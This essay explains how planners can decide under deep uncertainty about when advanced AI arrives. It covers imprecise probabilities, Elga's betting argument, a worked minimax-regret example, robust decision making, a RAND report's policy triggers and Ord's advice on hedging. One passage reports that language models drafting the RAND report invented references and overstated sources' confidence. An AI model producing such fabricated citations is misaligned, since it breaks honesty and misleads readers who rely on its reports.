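Lempert and colleagues accept that ordinary decision analysis, which weights each outcome by its probability, works well for many short-term problems. But they argue that over the long term, a radical invention or a revolution could decide the outcome, and nobody knows how likely those are. Consulting more experts doesn't solve this, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. In a political dispute, each side also tends to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted.

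### Keeping every distribution that fits

If a biased coin has landed heads on 83% of thousands of tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is clearly about 83%. But suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to justify 54%, 18% or any other exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, uses the bag example to explain the view that some evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, which he goes on to reject.

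An imprecise probability represents such a belief by a set of distributions. The believer keeps every distribution that is consistent with her evidence, so her probability of toothpaste might be the whole range from 10% to 80%. On the usual rule, she prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected payoff under all of them:

X is better than Y if E_p(X) > E_p(Y) for every distribution p in the set

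If X does better under some distributions and Y under others, she can't rank them.

A single distribution also can't easily represent having no idea. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, a reply to Elga, lists agnosticism as a serious difficulty for single distributions. For example, someone with no idea whether AGI will arrive by 2040 might say 50%. If she also has no idea whether it will arrive by 2060 and says 50% again, she has given zero probability to its arriving between 2040 and 2060, which she surely didn't intend.

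A critic of the *AI 2027* forecasts defended imprecise probabilities in an online exchange. He imagined wavering between 40 and 50 as the median for some input to a model. If he had no reason to favour either, or had reasons on both sides that he couldn't weigh against each other, he would keep the whole range from 40 to 50. But he would still reject some numbers. Given a choice between 2030 and 2060 as his median for AGI, he would reject 2060 because AI was progressing too fast for it to be reasonable. He trusted that intuition only because he had read a lot of research on timelines, and he thought a newcomer with the same intuition wouldn't be justified in relying on it.

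Another participant objected that a range of numbers isn't a probability, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. The critic replied that this record shows forecasters can be accurate to some degree of precision in some fields, but not how precise anyone can be about AGI. One of the people behind the forecasts agreed that nobody could determine the inputs precisely, but thought the model was still worth building because it made the reasoning easier to examine. These positions are compatible, since a forecaster can publish her model, run it with both 40 and 50, and report both resulting dates.

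### Turning down five dollars

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise probabilities, because such probabilities would allow her to turn down free money. His argument uses two bets on a single event, which can be any event, such as the arrival of human-level AI by 2040.

| | AI by 2040 | No AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" bet | lose $10 | win $15 |
| "Yes" bet | win $15 | lose $10 |
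| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Someone offers her the "no" bet and, as soon as she has decided, the "yes" bet. She knows in advance that both are coming, she learns nothing about AI in the meantime, and she cares only about the money.

Suppose her probability of AI by 2040 is the range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of the "no" bet runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of the "yes" bet from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Neither bet has a positive expected value across the whole range, so she may refuse both. But accepting both would have earned her $5 whatever happened. Someone with a single probability can't make this mistake, because she takes the "no" bet if her probability is below 60% and the "yes" bet if it is above 40%, so she always takes at least one.

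She could avoid the problem by always betting on the midpoint of her range, which is 45% here. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of using a range, because she would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if AI arrives by 2040 at exactly $45, and her evidence doesn't support an exact price any more than it does an exact probability.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. On one common version of this reply, she considers both bets before deciding on either. Accepting both is $5 better than refusing both under every distribution, so under her own rule she may not refuse both. This reply runs into difficulty if she refuses the "no" bet and then has to decide about the "yes" bet. She could have refused the "yes" bet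 if it had been the only one offered, and since she cares only about money, it is hard to see why a bet she has already turned down should matter.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a perfectly rational person could be bound by her earlier plan in this way. Ordinary people stick to plans all the time, so for them the constraint seems easy to accept. But Elga's example describes a mistake that institutions could easily make. A foundation might reject one project because it would help only if AI comes soon, and another because it would help only if AI comes late, although funding both would have done some good in either case. It can avoid this mistake by judging the projects together.

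### Three plans and two futures

An invented example shows how the choice of method affects a decision. A government can afford only one of three plans. Plan A is a crash programme to make existing AI systems safer. Plan B trains specialists who will be ready in fifteen years. Plan C sets up a permanent office to test new systems. "Early" means that human-level AI arrives within ten years, and payoffs are measured in points on an agreed scale of benefit.

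| Plan | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Expected payoff if "early" has a 10% chance | Expected payoff if "early" has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the chance of "early" is p, plan A has an expected payoff of 2 + 8p, plan B has 10 − 10p, and plan C always has 7. An official who settles on 35% gets 4.8, 6.5 and 7, so she chooses C. If she had settled on 25%, she would have got 4, 7.5 and 7 and chosen B. A single probability always gives her a ranking, but here the order of B and C depends on the difference between 25% and 35%, which her evidence may not justify.

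Suppose instead that she accepts any chance from 10% to 60%. Plan A is worse than C throughout that range, so she can drop it. She can't rank B and C, because B is better below 30% and C is better above it. Being unable to rank them is different from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slight improvement to C would make her prefer it. But with C at 7.1 points, B would still be better below 29%, so she still couldn't rank them.

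From the range, she can tell which plan to discard and which disagreement matters. Two advisers who put the chance of "early" at 40% and 55% would choose the same plan, but advisers at 25% and 35% would not. Lempert and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses probabilities in a long-term plan check how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. The check also exposes a weakness in the range, which is that choosing its ends can take as much judgment as choosing a median. Plan A drops out only if the chance of "early" is below 62.5%, so an official who had put the top of her range at 65% would have had to keep it.

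To choose between B and C, she could use a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed around 1950. The regret of a plan in some future is how far it falls short of the best plan for that future:

regret = best payoff available in that future − payoff of this plan

If AI comes early, the best payoff is 10, so the regrets of A, B and C are 0, 10 and 3. If it comes late, the best payoff is again 10, and the regrets are 8, 0 and 3. The largest regret is 8 for A, 10 for B and 3 for C. Savage's rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is C.

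This calculation used no probabilities, so evidence about them can't change its result. If she learned that the chance of "early" was at most 5%, plan B would have an expected payoff of at least 9.5, but C would still win under the rule. She can fix this by measuring regret in expected payoffs across her range of probabilities. At 10%, C falls 2 points short of B, and at 60%, B falls 3 points short of C. The largest shortfalls are 6.2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. C therefore wins again, but B would win if her range were 0% to 5%.

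A plan's regret also depends on which other plans are on the list. Adding a plan D that pays 18 if AI comes late and loses 5 if it comes early changes the largest regrets for plans A to D to 16, 10, 11 and 15. The rule now picks B, although nothing about B or C has changed. Lempert and colleagues mention other faults that Savage found. The rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and when a group uses it, an opinion has the same influence whether one person or a thousand people hold it.

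### From three stories to a million

Real governments face many more than two futures. Scenario planning describes a few of them, usually three or four, in some detail. In a common version that Lempert and colleagues describe, a group starts from a decision it has to make, such as whether to build a factory. It lists the forces that could affect the result and picks the ones that are both important and very uncertain. It then writes a story for each main combination of these forces, tests its options against the stories, and notes early signs that would show which story was coming true. The oil company Shell responded quickly when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, partly because its managers had already worked through a scenario with such a collapse.

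The book calls the choice of stories "ultimately arbitrary", and the one that matters may not be among them. People also prefer stories about a single dramatic event, which makes slow changes easy to overlook. A scenario can be mistaken for a prediction. In Forethought, Ord complains that many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although it was meant as an important illustration. He expects some people to treat the whole subject as discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully.

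The alternative that Lempert and colleagues propose, robust decision making, uses a computer to examine hundreds to millions of scenarios. Each combines one guess about how the world works with one strategy. The planners look for a strategy that does reasonably well across nearly all of them, even if it is the best in none. It works roughly like this:

1. The planners suggest a strategy that looks promising.
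2. The computer searches for plausible futures in which the strategy has a large regret.
3. The planners change the strategy to deal with those futures, or replace it.
4. They repeat the search until they can't find a better compromise, and write down the futures in which the strategy would still do badly.

Strategies that survive this process are often adaptive: they set out in advance how to respond to new information. When Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust. A strategy with a "safety valve" did better. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes this as a way to ensure that countries cut emissions without excessive cost.

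For AI, a programmer could generate thousands of arrival dates by varying the inputs to Cotra's model. Modeling what each strategy achieves would be harder, such as how much harm a testing office prevents if AI arrives in 2031, and nobody has a tested model of that. The computer also can't search futures that depend on something its programmers left out, and Cotra's experience suggests they would leave out several things. Planners can still do a cruder search by hand, taking each proposal and trying to describe a believable future in which it fails.

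### Probabilities by another name

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's beliefs form a single probability distribution, have a strong reply, which is that planners use probabilities even when they don't state them. Planners leave a 2029 plague that kills every computer scientist out of their AI scenarios because they think it extremely unlikely. They also rely on a probability when they decide that a future is "plausible" enough to include. Lempert and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that choosing a strategy implicitly classes some futures as unimportant.

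Likewise, an official who cares only about expected payoffs and chooses C from the three plans is acting as if the chance of early AI were between 30% and 62.5%. If she said so, her colleagues could challenge that judgment, but a list of scenarios may hide it from them and perhaps from her.

The reply works against people who claim to plan without probabilities, but less well against people who plan with imprecise ones. The official's choice is consistent with any probability in a range more than thirty percentage points wide, so it doesn't show that she secretly has one number in mind. She can also dismiss the plague if it is extremely unlikely under every distribution she accepts. But she has to state her range, or nobody can check what she has left out.

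### When to think again

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios, not as dates to plan around. They compare this with defence planning, in which planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, its consequences would be grave, and the response would take years to prepare.

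The report divides policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Much like plan C, technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would be useful whether it came in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make sense mainly if it is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly and decide in advance what would make them reconsider.

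Their proposed triggers include AI completing multiweek software projects and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither seems very far off, given Astra's week-long tasks and the 26% of research and development that Claude reportedly led at Anthropic. But "led" may not mean "substantially automated", and Anthropic is only one company, so officials would need to define the second trigger more exactly to tell whether anyone had reached it.

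Sarma and colleagues don't want the triggers to set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people will argue about what it means when a system crosses it. This is sensible, but a trigger that requires no action is easy to ignore. A government could instead commit to a formal review within, say, sixty days, and leave the outcome open.

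Different policies also need different triggers. The report recommends basing security measures on what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until AI measurably affects jobs and wages, but governments need years to set up the unemployment insurance and retraining they would then use.

Many people favor preparing early because they think being ready too soon does less harm than being ready too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules can burden small companies more than large ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time.

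Language models drafted most of the report, so the human researchers checked every citation. They found that the drafts sometimes invented references or overstated the confidence expressed in a source. At least one error remains in the report, which repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts predicted AI no better than non-experts. Human writers have made the same mistake, and the advice about triggers doesn't depend on it, but the error is a reason to check the report's factual claims against their sources.

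### The mayor and the volcano

Ord warns in Forethought that officials could misuse the uncertainty by picking whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also think it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but that doesn't justify her acting as if it certainly won't.

Another option is to wait until the experts agree, which is sometimes wise. But Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the changes are already happening, when governments would have time only for the bluntest responses. Putting off the decision is therefore one of the worst choices.

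Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this. People already working on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on an early date and neglecting anything that takes longer than a few years.

He points out that if transformative AI comes in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans that depend on who is in charge today would then be of little use. People would also have had time to found a new field of research or train a generation of students.

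Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He forecasts a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first and the book comes too late. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and if it was already much better than his next-best project, it still is. Work on AI safety may also do more good now, while few people are doing it, and Ord thinks this is sometimes a stronger reason to choose a quicker project than the risk of being too late.
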